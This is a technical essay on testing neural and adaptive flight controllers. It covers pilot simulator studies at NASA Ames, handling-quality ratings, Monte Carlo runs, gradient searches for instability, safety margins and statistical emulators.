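When a control surface jams, the pilot and an online-learning network both adapt to the damaged aircraft. Each also affects how the other adapts, so testing the network alone can miss problems that arise only when the two act together. NASA's Ames Research Center had test pilots and airline pilots fly neural controllers in transport simulators. In one study, with every tail surface frozen, all the pilots landed a simulated Boeing 747 using the neural controller, while only one landed it with the original controls. Much of the improvement came from a separate part of the design, which used the ailerons in place of the tail surfaces.

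### Two controllers that adapt

Habboush and Yildiz (2022) attribute the rarity of adaptive control in piloted aircraft to unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers. A simple model shows how one can arise. A pilot who is correcting an error, together with the aircraft, behaves roughly like

$$L(s) = \frac{K e^{-\tau s}}{s}, \qquad K = k_p b$$

where $k_p$ is how strongly the pilot reacts to an error, $b$ is how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick, and $\tau$ is the total delay. The loop becomes unstable when $K$ exceeds $\pi/2\tau$. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the limit is about 3.9.

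Suppose $K$ is 2.5 in the healthy aircraft and a jam halves $b$. Either the pilot or the network could bring $K$ back to 2.5 alone, the pilot by moving the stick twice as far and the network by restoring $b$. If the pilot compensates first and the network then restores $b$ before the pilot has noticed, $K$ becomes 5 and the aircraft oscillates until the pilot makes smaller stick movements.

The speed of learning therefore has to be chosen carefully. Larson and colleagues wanted the F-15's networks to adapt fast enough to help the pilot without causing transients that would interfere with the pilot's control. In *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, Trujillo and Gregory (2013) studied the effect of adaptation time. Pilots' controllability ratings improved most with a controller that took three seconds to adapt, and their workload also fell.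 The experiment also included displays showing how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using, but altitude errors and mental demand increased with the displays.

Jacklin (2008) warns in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that high adaptation gains often make the tracking error oscillate rapidly. Equations exist for choosing the best gain, but engineers can usually find the right compromise only in a high-fidelity simulator. Jacklin also explains that learning needs persistent excitation, meaning inputs varied enough to reveal how the aircraft responds. Engineers can add an artificial signal to provide it, but this makes steady flight less precise.

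A pilot's control inputs also provide excitation. In a study of unwanted coupling between pilots and aircraft, the National Academies describe "stick pumping", in which pilots deliberately move the stick back and forth to sense how the aircraft responds. In an aircraft with an online-learning network, this would also train the network. Two pilots with different habits could therefore end up flying different controllers, which is one reason to test with more than one pilot.

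### Test cards and ratings

A test card lists the task the pilot will fly and the criteria for judging it. A card for landing with a frozen tail might contain the following (the limits are invented).

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Ten miles from the runway, 3,000 feet, landing flaps |
| Weather | Light turbulence |
| Failure | All tail surfaces frozen at trim |
| Controller | Learning on, weights reset to zero |
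| Task | Follow the approach path and land |
| Desired performance | Touch down within 250 feet of the aiming point |
| Adequate performance | Touch down within 750 feet of the aiming point |
| After the run | Give handling ratings for pitch and roll, then an oscillation rating |

The pilot reaches a Cooper–Harper rating by answering three questions in order. If the pilot cannot keep control throughout the task, the rating is 10. If the aircraft is controllable but the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If adequate performance is possible but the aircraft needs improvement, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement, the rating is 1, 2 or 3. Within each group, the choice depends mainly on how hard the pilot has to work to compensate for the aircraft's faults.

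The rating has to account for the pilot's effort because a skilled pilot can often achieve the same result in a good aircraft and a poor one. The rating also depends on the card's limits. A 4 means the pilot achieved desired performance with moderate compensation, and a 5 means the pilot achieved only adequate performance with considerable compensation. On the card above, widening the desired zone from 250 to 400 feet could turn a 5 into a 4 without any change to the aircraft.

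Averaging the ratings also requires care, because the numbers are labels for descriptions and the steps between them are not necessarily equal. If one pilot is satisfied with the aircraft and gives it a 3, and another cannot do the task and gives it a 7, the average of 5 describes neither pilot's experience.

To measure what learning adds, each pilot should fly the same card with learning on and with it off. The order matters because pilots improve with practice. Let $n$ be the improvement due to the network and $p$ the improvement due to having flown the card once already. A pilot who flies first without learning and then with it will show a difference of $n + p$. A pilot who flies in the opposite order will show $n - p$. With equal numbers of pilots in each order,

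$$\frac{(n + p) + (n - p)}{2} = n$$

If each effect is worth one rating point, the first pilot's rating improves by two points and the second's doesn't change, but the average improvement of one point is correct. This works only if practice helps equally in both orders, which may not be true if pilots learn a technique that suits only one of the controllers.

### The Ames study of flight and propulsion control

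*Intelligent Control Approaches for Aircraft Applications*, by KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet, reports a study of an integrated neural flight and propulsion control system. The system's design resembled the F-15's second-generation controller, and a fixed-weight network supplied the aerodynamic estimates for the inversion.

The system could also use the aircraft's controls in unusual ways. If a pitch command exceeded what the elevators could provide, the system sent the remainder to the ailerons, moving both in the same direction, and then to the engines. This method, called a daisy chain, did not require the system to identify what had failed.

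Six NASA test pilots flew selected manoeuvres, approaches and landings, and three two-pilot airline crews made complete flights. The simulator had a moving cockpit with a 180-degree view and simulated a twin-engined airliner about the size of a Boeing 757. For comparison, the study included a cable-driven controller and a conventional fly-by-wire controller, in which the stick commands a rate of rotation and the aircraft holds its attitude when the pilot lets go.

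The failures included control surfaces frozen at neutral or to one side, a runaway stabiliser trim and shifts in the centre of gravity. Some tests removed the tail controls or pushed the remaining surfaces to their limits. Others deliberately introduced faults into the controller to measure how much it could adapt.

The controller faults gave the clearest comparison of flying with learning on and off. In a sample case, the pilot flew the same set of manoeuvres three times, first without adaptation, then with untrained networks, and finally with the networks trained during the second run. The errors in roll rate and pitch rate fell from the first run to the second and fell again in the third. Pilots reported a "big difference". The lateral rating improved from 6.7 to 3.8 and the longitudinal rating from 6.6 to 4.2.

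These are large improvements, from the edge of inadequate handling to minor but annoying deficiencies. But the sample case uses the order that gives $n + p$. The F-15 pilot who improved from 5 to 3 with practice alone shows that $p$ can be as much as two points. If the Ames pilots all flew in that order, part of the 2.9-point lateral improvement may have come from practice. A fourth set with learning switched off again would have helped to separate the effects of learning and practice. Also, the faults were in the controller, so the ratings do not show how much learning helps when the aircraft itself has changed.

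For the runaway stabiliser trim, KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet compare the neural system as a whole with the two other controllers, so their results cannot separate the benefit of learning from that of the daisy chain or the underlying control law. They conclude that the system could significantly increase survival rates, but the best evidence on landings comes from a later Ames study.

### Landing a 747 with a frozen tail

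In *Control Reallocation Strategies for Damage Adaptation in Transport Class Aircraft*, Gundy-Burlet, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2003) tested a similar neural controller in full-motion simulators of the Boeing 747-400 and C-17 military transport. Three NASA test pilots and one airline pilot flew the 747 simulator and compared the neural controller with the aircraft's normal cable and hydraulic controls, which include an automatic yaw damper.

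With the tail frozen at trim, only one pilot landed the aircraft using its normal controls, and that pilot had extensive experience of steering with engine thrust. All the pilots landed safely with the neural controller. One version of the test had moderate turbulence and low visibility, and another aircraft came into view on the runway. At 500 feet the pilots received an order to switch to the adjacent runway, and they still landed safely.

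The neural controller did this by using the ailerons for pitch. The inboard pair proved too weak, so the team used the outboard pair as well. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues state that without this reallocation, the neural controller would have had no significant advantage over the normal controls. The tail-failure landings therefore show the value of reallocating the controls, but not that a non-learning controller with the same daisy chain would have failed.

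The team used the pilots' movements of the control column to estimate workload. For each landing it calculated the average size and average speed of the movements:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T |\delta|\,dt, \qquad R = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T |\dot{\delta}|\,dt$$

where $\delta$ is the column's deflection and $T$ the length of the run. With the tail frozen and the neural controller on, $D$ in pitch was smaller than for an undamaged 747 on its normal controls, but $R$ was higher than in any of the undamaged cases. The pilots were making smaller but faster corrections, and $D$ alone would have given too favourable a picture.

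Gundy-Burlet and colleagues suspect the daisy chain's dead bands. The controller did not know that the elevators were frozen, so it used up their range before moving the ailerons. If $c$ is the pitch command and $c_{max}$ the elevator limit, the command sent to the ailerons is

$$\delta_{ail} = \begin{cases} 0 & |c| \le c_{max} \\ c - c_{max} & c > c_{max} \\ c + c_{max} & c < -c_{max} \end{cases}$$

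If the limit were 20 degrees, for example, a command of 15 degrees would do nothing and a command of 22 degrees would move the ailerons by 2 degrees. To reverse the correction, the command would have to cross a 40-degree range in which the aircraft does not respond. In the pilot model above, the time spent crossing that range acts like extra delay.

Another test froze the stabiliser three degrees nose-down and the rudder five degrees to one side. With the normal controls, the average pitch deflection of the column was about four times its undamaged value, and all the pilots asked the co-pilot to help hold the force. The neural controller greatly reduced the deflections in pitch and roll. It did not share controls between axes this time, so the daisy chain cannot explain the result. But the pilots had to trim the normal controls by hand, while the neural controller held the aircraft's attitude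 automatically. An ordinary fly-by-wire controller would also have held the attitude automatically, but the test did not include one.

The pilots' need to know what the controller was doing also affected the design. In earlier experiments, steering with the engines worked well only if the cockpit throttles moved to show the pilot what was happening. The simulators lacked independently driven throttles, which was one reason the team left the engines out of the neural controller.

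### Three ways of sharing the controls on the C-17

Five pilots from NASA and the US Air Force flew the simulated C-17. They compared only neural controllers, which differed in how they divided each command among the control surfaces. The team left out the C-17's own controller because the simulator had only an early version of it, which would have made the comparison unfair. The pilots' ratings therefore can't be used to compare flying with and without learning.

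The daisy chain worked as on the 747. A second method used linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution within fixed limits, to produce the desired rotation with the smallest deflections and the lowest drag. The third followed a fixed table. The engineers derived it from the linear-programming solutions, then adjusted it by hand to avoid deflections that might damage the structure. They expected the table to be easier to certify. The table also brought in the secondary surfaces early, which reduced the dead bands.

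| Failure | Daisy chain | Linear programming | Fixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tail surfaces frozen | Similar in pitch, with dead bands | Similar in pitch, with dead bands | Better and more consistent ratings |
| All ailerons and spoilers frozen | Average lateral rating 6.6 | Between the other two | Average lateral rating 5.2 |
| Two engines lost on one side after take-off | Less work than the real aircraft | Less work than the real aircraft | Less work than the real aircraft, and slightly preferred |
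| A series of failures during a steep descent | Level 2 on average | Level 1 on average | Level 2 on average |

With the ailerons and spoilers frozen, the daisy chain rolled the aircraft by first yawing it with the rudders. This is slow, and pilots found it hard to make fine corrections near the ground.

The last test imitated repeated missile hits. The stabiliser froze at 23,000 feet and two elevators at 20,000. The upper rudder went hard over at 17,000 feet, a flap failed at 15,000, and an aileron and two spoilers followed by 13,000. An outboard engine seized after landing, as the engines came out of reverse thrust. These failures did not produce dead bands, so the table lost its main advantage. The table also ran out of nose-up control during part of the descent, and the crew had to reconfigure the aircraft quickly.

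The table looked like the best choice in tests of single failures, but the cascade reversed the ranking. The published F-15 tests did not include this kind of combined failure. Every pilot met the failures in the same order, so the result may not apply to other combinations.

Piloted tests also revealed a fault that a test ending at touchdown would have missed. In an earlier study, the neural controller had handed over to a simple controller as soon as the wheels touched the ground. This removed the correction for the damage, and the aircraft became hard to control. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues obtained acceptable results by leaving the neural controller on until the aircraft had slowed down on the runway.

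### Piloted tests for the F-15 and later controllers

NASA and the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas planned to have pilots evaluate their neural software in a simulator before installing it in an F-15, probably in 1997. Doyle, in FlightGlobal, quoted Jorgensen as saying that F-15 test pilots would "fly the simulator through the full performance envelope". The article describes the plan and gives no ratings.

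According to Tech Briefs, the fixed-weight controller that first flew, in 1999, recalculated its feedback gains by solving the Riccati equation, which is standard for finding optimal gains. Its pilots therefore flew with changing gains but did not have to adapt to a network that was still learning.

Nguyen's later paper, *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*, combined the two approaches used in the first and second generations of IFCS. An indirect method updates the model of the aircraft, and a sigma-pi network corrects only the error that remains. The network can then use a smaller adaptation gain, which reduces the risk of oscillation. Nguyen reports that the controller improved command tracking for a damaged transport aircraft and in a study with a pilot in the simulator. However, an aircraft that follows commands closely can still be unpleasant or tiring to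 fly.

In *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies for a Generic Transport Aircraft Simulation*, Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues tested seven learning methods for adaptive controllers without pilots before planned handling evaluations in a high-fidelity simulator. All seven had the same basic controller and inputs, and the team tuned each against the same time-delay requirement. Otherwise, pilots might prefer one method only because it was better tuned.

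Campbell and colleagues also based the simulated aircraft on wind tunnel data but gave the controller a model calculated by a separate computer program. If both had used the same data, the controller's model would have matched the undamaged aircraft perfectly, and the controller would have looked unrealistically robust. Any piloted study could benefit from the same precaution.

(Whether these seven controllers count as neural is partly a matter of labels. Campbell and colleagues point out that their inputs are not necessarily the curved functions typical of neural networks. But the F-15's second-generation networks were also weighted sums of simple inputs, and NASA called them neural.)

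### How far to trust a piloted study

Four or five pilots are few. If a new controller made no difference and pilots chose their favourite at random, four pilots would all choose the same one in

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

of such studies. With six pilots the figure is 1 in 32. Landings leave even more doubt about safety, since a controller that failed half the time would still give four safe landings out of four in one study in 16. The 747 result is more convincing than these numbers suggest because it has a clear physical explanation. A frozen tail cannot control pitch, and the ailerons can. Smaller differences, such as the C-17 pilots' slight preference for the table after losing two engines, have no such support. Adding pilots helps more than adding runs by the same pilots, whose habits stay much the same.

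Pilots who know what is about to fail can prepare for it. On the F-15 they selected the failure themselves, whereas they would first have to recognise a real jam. Testers can hide the type and moment of the failure and mix in flights with no failure at all. The airline crews' complete flights at Ames and the late change of runway were closer to an ordinary flight with an unexpected problem. But each surprise works only once per pilot, so testing this way requires more pilots.

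A moving simulator reproduces only part of what a pilot feels. An acceleration of 0.3g would carry the cockpit about 1.5 metres in the first second, close to the limit of many motion platforms, so the platform starts each movement and then fades it out. It can tilt the cockpit to imitate a longer acceleration, but it cannot hold a pilot at 3g. A pilot who sees a movement without feeling it may react later. In the model above, increasing the delay from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds lowers the stability limit from about 3.9 to 3.1, so a simulator may show an oscillation that would not occur in flight. It may also miss an oscillation that starts when a real jolt moves the pilot's arm. The best check is to repeat the most important cases in flight with injected failures.

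A pilot can also give a good handling rating despite an oscillation. If the desired limit is 5 mils and the gunsight swings by 3 mils, the pilot has still achieved desired performance. On the F-15, one pilot's handling rating improved even though the pilot noticed a stronger tendency to oscillate. The National Academies regard a brief, small "bobble" as normal, so testers need to know how large an oscillation is and whether it dies away.

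Demanding tasks make hidden oscillations easier to find. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, had two pilots fly tasks in an F-18 meant to provoke bad interactions with adaptive controllers. Hanson, Miller and colleagues, in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, used a piloted aircraft to look for such interactions in a NASA rocket's steering system. Pilots gave an oscillation rating after every run, and the engineers checked it against the recorded signals. The recording can reveal an oscillation the pilot did not notice, and the pilot can explain a deliberate stick movement that looks alarming in the recording.

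A team can test only as many conditions as its pilots have time to fly. Habboush and Yildiz propose a mathematical model of a pilot who adapts, with a realistic delay, while flying an adaptive controller. A computer could run such a model far more often than a person could fly, and in the same way each time. The model would reproduce only the kinds of adaptation its designers had included, so the team would still need real pilots to reveal unusual techniques, such as the diagonal stick movements that F-15 pilots adopted without realising it.

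## Monte Carlo runs and searches for unsafe conditions

Simulations without a pilot can run unattended, so a team can try thousands of combinations of speed, damage, wind and sensor error. Drawing the combinations at random lets engineers estimate how often the controller would fail. A search uses the results of earlier runs to help choose the next ones. It usually finds failures sooner but does not show how likely they are. NASA engineers developed tools for both approaches while working on IFCS, but some of the best-documented examples involve controllers that were not neural.

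### The procedure

In a Monte Carlo test, engineers list the quantities they are unsure about, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and sensor errors, and give each one a range and a probability distribution. For every run, the computer draws a value for each quantity, simulates the flight and compares the results with limits on, for example, sideslip or acceleration. The engineers then look for what the failed runs have in common.

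In *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis*, Baumann, Bahm and colleagues describe the whole procedure for an unmanned NASA aircraft that reached Mach 9.6 under a conventional controller. They varied 286 quantities over ranges based on measurement errors, the spread of test data or engineering judgement. The pitching-moment coefficient, for instance, could be wrong by 18 to 27 per cent, depending on the Mach number.

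Most of the quantities had uniform distributions, which makes the runs harsher because extreme values are as likely as central ones. If a range extends three standard deviations either side of the middle, a normal distribution puts only about 4 per cent of its values more than two standard deviations out, while a uniform distribution over the same range puts a third of them there.

Some combinations are physically impossible because a solid object's moment of inertia about one axis cannot exceed the sum of its moments about the other two. The team's program discarded values that broke this rule and drew again. It also set the random seed for each run, so the engineers could repeat any run exactly.

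For each signal, the program listed the highest and lowest values and the runs that produced them. In a printed sample, run 629 had the fastest roll, at 308 degrees per second, while the average maximum across runs was 79. The engineers also plotted the extremes against each uncertain quantity. The vehicle was most sensitive to the angles, altitude and speed at which it separated from its booster rocket. The engineers then tried the most influential quantities at or beyond the ends of their ranges, and chose about 20 runs to repeat on the real flight computer.

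For an online-learning network, the list must also include the starting weights, the moment of the failure and the pilot's movements. Beginning each run with a random series of manoeuvres is better than drawing the weights at random, which would produce many combinations that never occur in flight. The manoeuvres give the weights a realistic history before the failure.

### The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool

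Jacklin and colleagues describe a tool, the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test (ANCT), but give no results from it. ANCT runs a Simulink model of the controller and aircraft. The engineer enters the requirements for success and a minimum, maximum and step size for each input. The tool simulates every combination and stores the inputs and results in a database.

Halving the steps is expensive. With four inputs, going from five values each to nine raises the number of runs from $5^4 = 625$ to $9^4 = 6{,}561$. (The n-way tests described in the next section are one way to shrink such a grid.)

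A grid shows trends clearly when there are only one or two inputs. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues varied the F-15's canard multiplier from −0.5 to 2 in simulations at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The network noticeably reduced the pitch overshoot after the failure when the multiplier was negative, but not when it was positive. This fits the rough formula given earlier, in which a multiplier above 1 makes the aircraft more stable in pitch and leaves the network little to correct.

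The simulations also showed no difference in the response to the stick after the failure, even at −0.5. Yet both pilots who flew that failure in 2006 gave better ratings with the network on for formation flying, a more demanding task.

ANCT can also add random numbers to the inputs, which turns the grid into a Monte Carlo test. In either case, it gives each run a score as well as a pass or fail. The engineer chooses the signals, the part of the run to examine and the formula. If sideslip $\beta$ must stay within 5 degrees, for example, the score could be

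$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_t |\beta(t)|}{5} - 1$$

A run that reaches 2 degrees scores −0.6, one that reaches 4.9 scores −0.02, and one that reaches 6 scores 0.2. The first two runs pass, but conditions close to those of the second are a much better place to look for failures.

The time window used for scoring is especially important for a learning controller. If the weights grow slowly and the aircraft starts to oscillate after 30 seconds, a score based on the first 10 seconds will rate the run as safe.

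The tool's genetic algorithm can use the scores to choose further runs. Such an algorithm starts with a random group of runs, keeps those with the worst results and mixes their inputs. For example, if one bad run used Mach 0.9 and a canard multiplier of −0.5, and another used Mach 0.6 and a multiplier of −1.5, a mixture might use Mach 0.9 and a multiplier of −1.5. Small random changes keep the group varied. After several generations, most of the runs are close to the worst conditions found so far, so the proportion that fail cannot be used to estimate the probability of failure in flight.

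### How much a clean set of random runs proves

If the probability of failure in one run is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent runs will all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If $p$ were higher than this bound, the chance of $n$ clean runs would be less than 5 per cent.

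| Upper bound on failure probability | Runs needed, with no failures | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

A thousand processors would cut the 95 years to about five weeks, so computing time need not rule out even the last row if the simulation is fast. It is harder to show that the simulation is accurate enough for such a small number to be meaningful.

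The formula does not include the number of uncertain quantities, so 299 runs without a failure support a bound of 1 per cent whether the engineers vary three quantities or 286. But the runs can easily miss a failure that requires several unlikely values at once. Suppose the controller fails only when four independent, uniformly distributed quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. This happens once in 10,000 runs on average, so a set of 1,600 runs has a 15 per cent chance of including such a failure.

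Baumann and colleagues chose 1,600 runs for the final analysis before the second X-43A flight because statistics such as the largest normal acceleration had levelled off. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,600 clean runs would support a bound of about 0.19 per cent on the failure probability. The levelling off does not strengthen that bound, because a rare type of failure does not affect the statistics until it occurs in a run.

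A single failure in 299 runs raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. Bringing it back to 1 per cent takes 473 runs in total, with no further failures. If the engineers correct the software instead, they should repeat the failed run to check the repair and restart the count with new random values, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

All these figures refer to failures in the simulation, with values drawn from the chosen distributions. If a controller fails whenever the signal delay exceeds 80 milliseconds, and the engineers draw delays uniformly between 40 and 80, every run will pass, no matter how many they do. If they extend the range to 90, about one run in five will fail, even though the controller is the same.

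The X-43A flights show that a cause missing from the simulations can matter more than the number of runs. Of the 286 quantities, 105 described errors in the inertial sensors, and only five described the performance of the engine and its fuel system. On the Mach 7 flight, opening the door in front of the engine pushed the nose up, although the simulations had predicted that it would go down. After the engine test, the angle of attack oscillated in a way not seen in any of the runs.

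The engineers widened the engine uncertainties, and on the Mach 10 flight the response to the opening door fell within the predicted range. But after the test, air began to flow through the engine, an effect the simulator did not model, and the aircraft rocked by as much as 20 degrees either side of the commanded bank angle. Both flights met their objectives because the controller had enough margin. Baumann and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo analysis can give "a false sense of security" if engineers believe their ranges are cautious.

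### Following the gradient towards instability

RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation) was an attempt to find unstable conditions in as few runs as possible. According to Jacklin and colleagues, it works with existing nonlinear simulations and follows the gradient, the direction in which stability falls fastest. They do not report what it found.

As a hypothetical example, let $a$ and $b$ be two uncertain quantities, measured in standard deviations from their expected values, and let $M$ be the phase margin in degrees.

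| Run | $a$ | $b$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.2 |

The margin falls by 6 degrees for each unit of $a$ and 8 for each unit of $b$, so near the expected case

$$M \approx 30 - 6a - 8b$$

The margin falls fastest when $a$ and $b$ increase in the ratio 6 to 8. If the slope stayed the same, the margin would reach zero at $a = 1.8$ and $b = 2.4$. In practice the slope changes, so a search takes a short step in that direction and estimates the slope again.

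If only one quantity changes, the aircraft becomes unstable when $a$ reaches 5 or $b$ reaches 3.75. Testing each separately up to 3 would therefore find no failure, even though a combination well inside those limits fails.

Estimating the slope this way takes one run for the starting point and one for each uncertain quantity, so each step takes 11 runs with ten quantities and would take 287 with the X-43A's 286. If the simulation includes turbulence, all the runs in a step should use the same gusts. Otherwise a small difference between two runs may come from the gusts instead of the quantity the engineer changed.

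If there are two unsafe regions, a gradient search may also miss one of them, because it moves only downhill from its starting point. Starting from several of the worst Monte Carlo runs reduces this risk, and Jacklin and colleagues suggest using RASCLE as part of a Monte Carlo evaluation.

The dead zones in the F-15's networks would also have hindered the search. While the errors stay inside a dead zone, changing the adaptation gain has no effect, so the slope for that gain is exactly zero and doesn't show which way to change it. A slightly sharper manoeuvre may start the network learning, and the gain may then have a large effect. Weight caps and automatic disengagement can cause similar sudden changes.

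### The parametric safety margin

The parametric safety margin measures how far conditions can move from the expected case before the controller breaks a requirement. The engineers write each requirement as a function $g_j(p)$ of the uncertain parameters $p$, which is negative when the controller meets the requirement. Around the expected values $\bar{p}$ they draw a box whose half-widths $n_i$ reflect the uncertainty in each parameter. They then enlarge the box until it touches a failure:

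$$\tilde{\alpha} = \min_{p \,:\, \text{some } g_j(p) \ge 0} \; \max_i \frac{|p_i - \bar{p}_i|}{n_i}, \qquad \rho = \tilde{\alpha}\,\lVert n \rVert$$

Here $\tilde{\alpha}$ is the enlargement, $\lVert n \rVert$ is the distance from the centre of the original box to its corner, and $\rho$ is the margin.

For the two quantities in the last example, take both half-widths as 1 and require the phase margin to stay above zero. At the worst corner of the box, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\tilde{\alpha}$, so

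$$30 - 6\tilde{\alpha} - 8\tilde{\alpha} = 0, \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = 2.14, \qquad \rho = 2.14\sqrt{2} = 3.03$$

The controller meets the requirement whenever both quantities are less than 2.14 units from their expected values. The separate margins for the two quantities, 5 and 3.75, would have suggested a much larger safe region.

A Monte Carlo test samples points from a region, while this method covers every point in the box. But the guarantee depends on finding the nearest failure. If the search misses it and finds a more distant one, the calculated margin will be too large and will overstate safety.

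Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, calculated margins for a simulated airliner-sized aircraft. They used the shape and aerodynamic data of the C-5, a large military transport, but made the rest of the model similar to NASA's Generic Transport Model. They compared a conventional controller with and without an adaptive part, which was not a neural network and adjusted the controller's gains directly.

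The requirements limited the acceleration to 2.5g and also set limits on the error at the end of the manoeuvre and the total tracking error. The team varied one parameter at a time.

| What varied | Conventional margin | Adaptive margin | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial angle of attack | Not given | Not given | +4.0% |
| Centre of gravity, forward or back (fraction of wing chord) | 0.175 | 0.197 | +11.4% |
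| Centre of gravity, sideways (fraction of wingspan) | 0.0029 | 0.0069 | +133% |
| Loss of effect, both ailerons | 6.6% | 10% | +63.6% |
| Loss of effect, both elevators | 33% | 42% | +27.3% |
| Loss of effect, one aileron | 14% | 20% | +46.7% |
| Loss of thrust, one outboard engine | 1.7% | 2.9% | +70.6% |
| Time for which one elevator is locked (seconds) | 1.1 | 2.1 | +88.9% |
| Delay in all the controls | Not given | Not given | −13.9% |

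(Some of the percentages do not match the printed margins. Going from 6.6 to 10 is an increase of about 52 per cent, not 64.)

The 1.7 per cent margin for engine thrust marks the point at which the tracking-error requirement failed, which does not mean that the aircraft went out of control beyond it. The team had set the limit for tracking error at a multiple of the conventional controller's error on the undamaged aircraft. The engine figures are puzzling, because in an example in the same report the adaptive controller meets the requirements after one engine has lost 40 per cent of its effect.

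Delay was the exception to the general improvement. With a delay of 0.74 seconds, the conventional controller met the requirements and the adaptive one did not. The F-15's network had a similar effect at a canard multiplier of −0.5, where it reduced the delay the aircraft could tolerate. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Matsutani, Gibson and colleagues reported an improvement in all eight of their cases, a conclusion that changed when delay was added as a parameter.

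Neither paper calculates a margin for several parameters varied together. Each includes one run that combines weaker elevators, ailerons and rudders with a shifted centre of gravity and a small upset in angle of attack. In that run, the adaptive controller followed its commands well, while the conventional controller became unstable. The result is encouraging, but a single combination does not show how close the nearest failure is.

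### Fitting an emulator to the F-15 simulation

A statistical emulator is a fast approximation of a slow simulator. Engineers fit it to completed simulator runs, and it predicts the result for new inputs with an estimate of the uncertainty. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) describes an emulator fitted to an early prototype simulation of the second-generation IFCS.

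They varied the gains on the stick and pedals, a damping coefficient, the proportional gains, another yaw gain and the networks' learning rates. Altitude, initial speed and the pilot's actions stayed the same. After one second, the simulated pilot commanded maximum roll, pitch and yaw together, held the command for a second, reversed it for another second and then returned the controls to neutral.

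Of the 967 runs, 569 (59 per cent) became unstable before the simulation ended. The runs varied design settings, not flight conditions, and the prototype could not always stabilise the aircraft after a failure. The percentage therefore mainly shows how many of the settings tried were unsuitable for one harsh manoeuvre, not how often the F-15 would have lost control.

The emulator uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar inputs usually give similar results. In the form that He and colleagues give as an example, the correlation between the results for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

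$$c(x, x') = \exp\left(-\sum_i r_i (x_i - x'_i)^2\right)$$

where $r_i$ sets how quickly the correlation fades as input $i$ changes. With one input and $r = 1$, the correlation is 0.78 for inputs 0.5 apart and 0.02 for inputs 2 apart. Suppose the team has done only one run, at $x = 0$, and knows the average and spread of results in advance. The emulator has no uncertainty at 0. At 0.5, the standard deviation of its prediction is 63 per cent of what it would have been without the run. At 2, the run has made almost no difference.

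This assumption fails where a small change makes stable flight unstable. He and colleagues therefore used a version that divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate model in each. They first predicted whether a run would succeed or fail, then predicted its other results. They fitted the emulator to 867 runs and tested it on the other 100.

| Actual result | Emulator predicted failure | Emulator predicted success |
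|---|---|---|
| Failure | 59 | 3 |
| Success | 8 | 30 |

The emulator was right 89 times. Predicting failure every time would have been right 62 times, so the emulator had learned something useful. But of the 33 runs it predicted would succeed, three (about 9 per cent) failed. It therefore missed three of the 62 failures, a rate of about 5 per cent, but because the sample is small, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about 12 per cent.

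Among the runs that failed, the average error in predicting when they would fail was about 34 time steps, or a third of a second. A single model for successes and failures together had an average error of 369 steps. The emulator did badly when He and colleagues also asked it to sort failures into early, middle and late groups. It misclassified all five late failures in the test set, probably because it had few examples to learn from. (They give the total number of errors in that test as both 21 and 27.)

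He and colleagues had not yet used the emulator to map the boundary between success and failure or to choose new runs near it, but they described both as next steps. If the emulator gave three untried settings failure probabilities of 2, 50 and 97 per cent, running the one at 50 per cent would usually be the most informative. The result would show which side of the boundary that setting is on, and the engineers could then refit the emulator and choose another run.

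They also planned to allow inputs that change over time, such as a pilot's stick movements. With the same preset movements in every run, the emulator could not learn how a pilot and a network might disturb each other.

### What the methods miss

Random sampling, gradient search and boundary estimation fail in different ways. Suppose, for example, that a small unsafe pocket lies some distance from the main unsafe region and covers a tenth of the range of each of two quantities. The pocket fills 1 per cent of the area, so 299 uniform random runs have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. With six quantities, a pocket a tenth as wide as each range would fill only a millionth of the space, and the same chance would require about three million runs.

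| Method | Most useful for | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Estimating how often the simulated controller fails | Those that need several unlikely values together |
| Gradient search | Finding a bad combination in few runs | Those in a separate region, or beyond a flat stretch or sudden jump |
| Boundary estimation | Mapping the edge of the safe region when runs are slow | Those in a pocket with no runs nearby, where the emulator assumes that results change smoothly |

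A gradient search could find the pocket in very few runs if it started nearby, but otherwise it might go straight to the main unsafe region. Thirty evenly spread runs could easily miss the pocket, and an emulator fitted to them might then predict success there with little uncertainty. A team that chose new runs only near the known boundary would never correct this error, so some of the new runs should be random.

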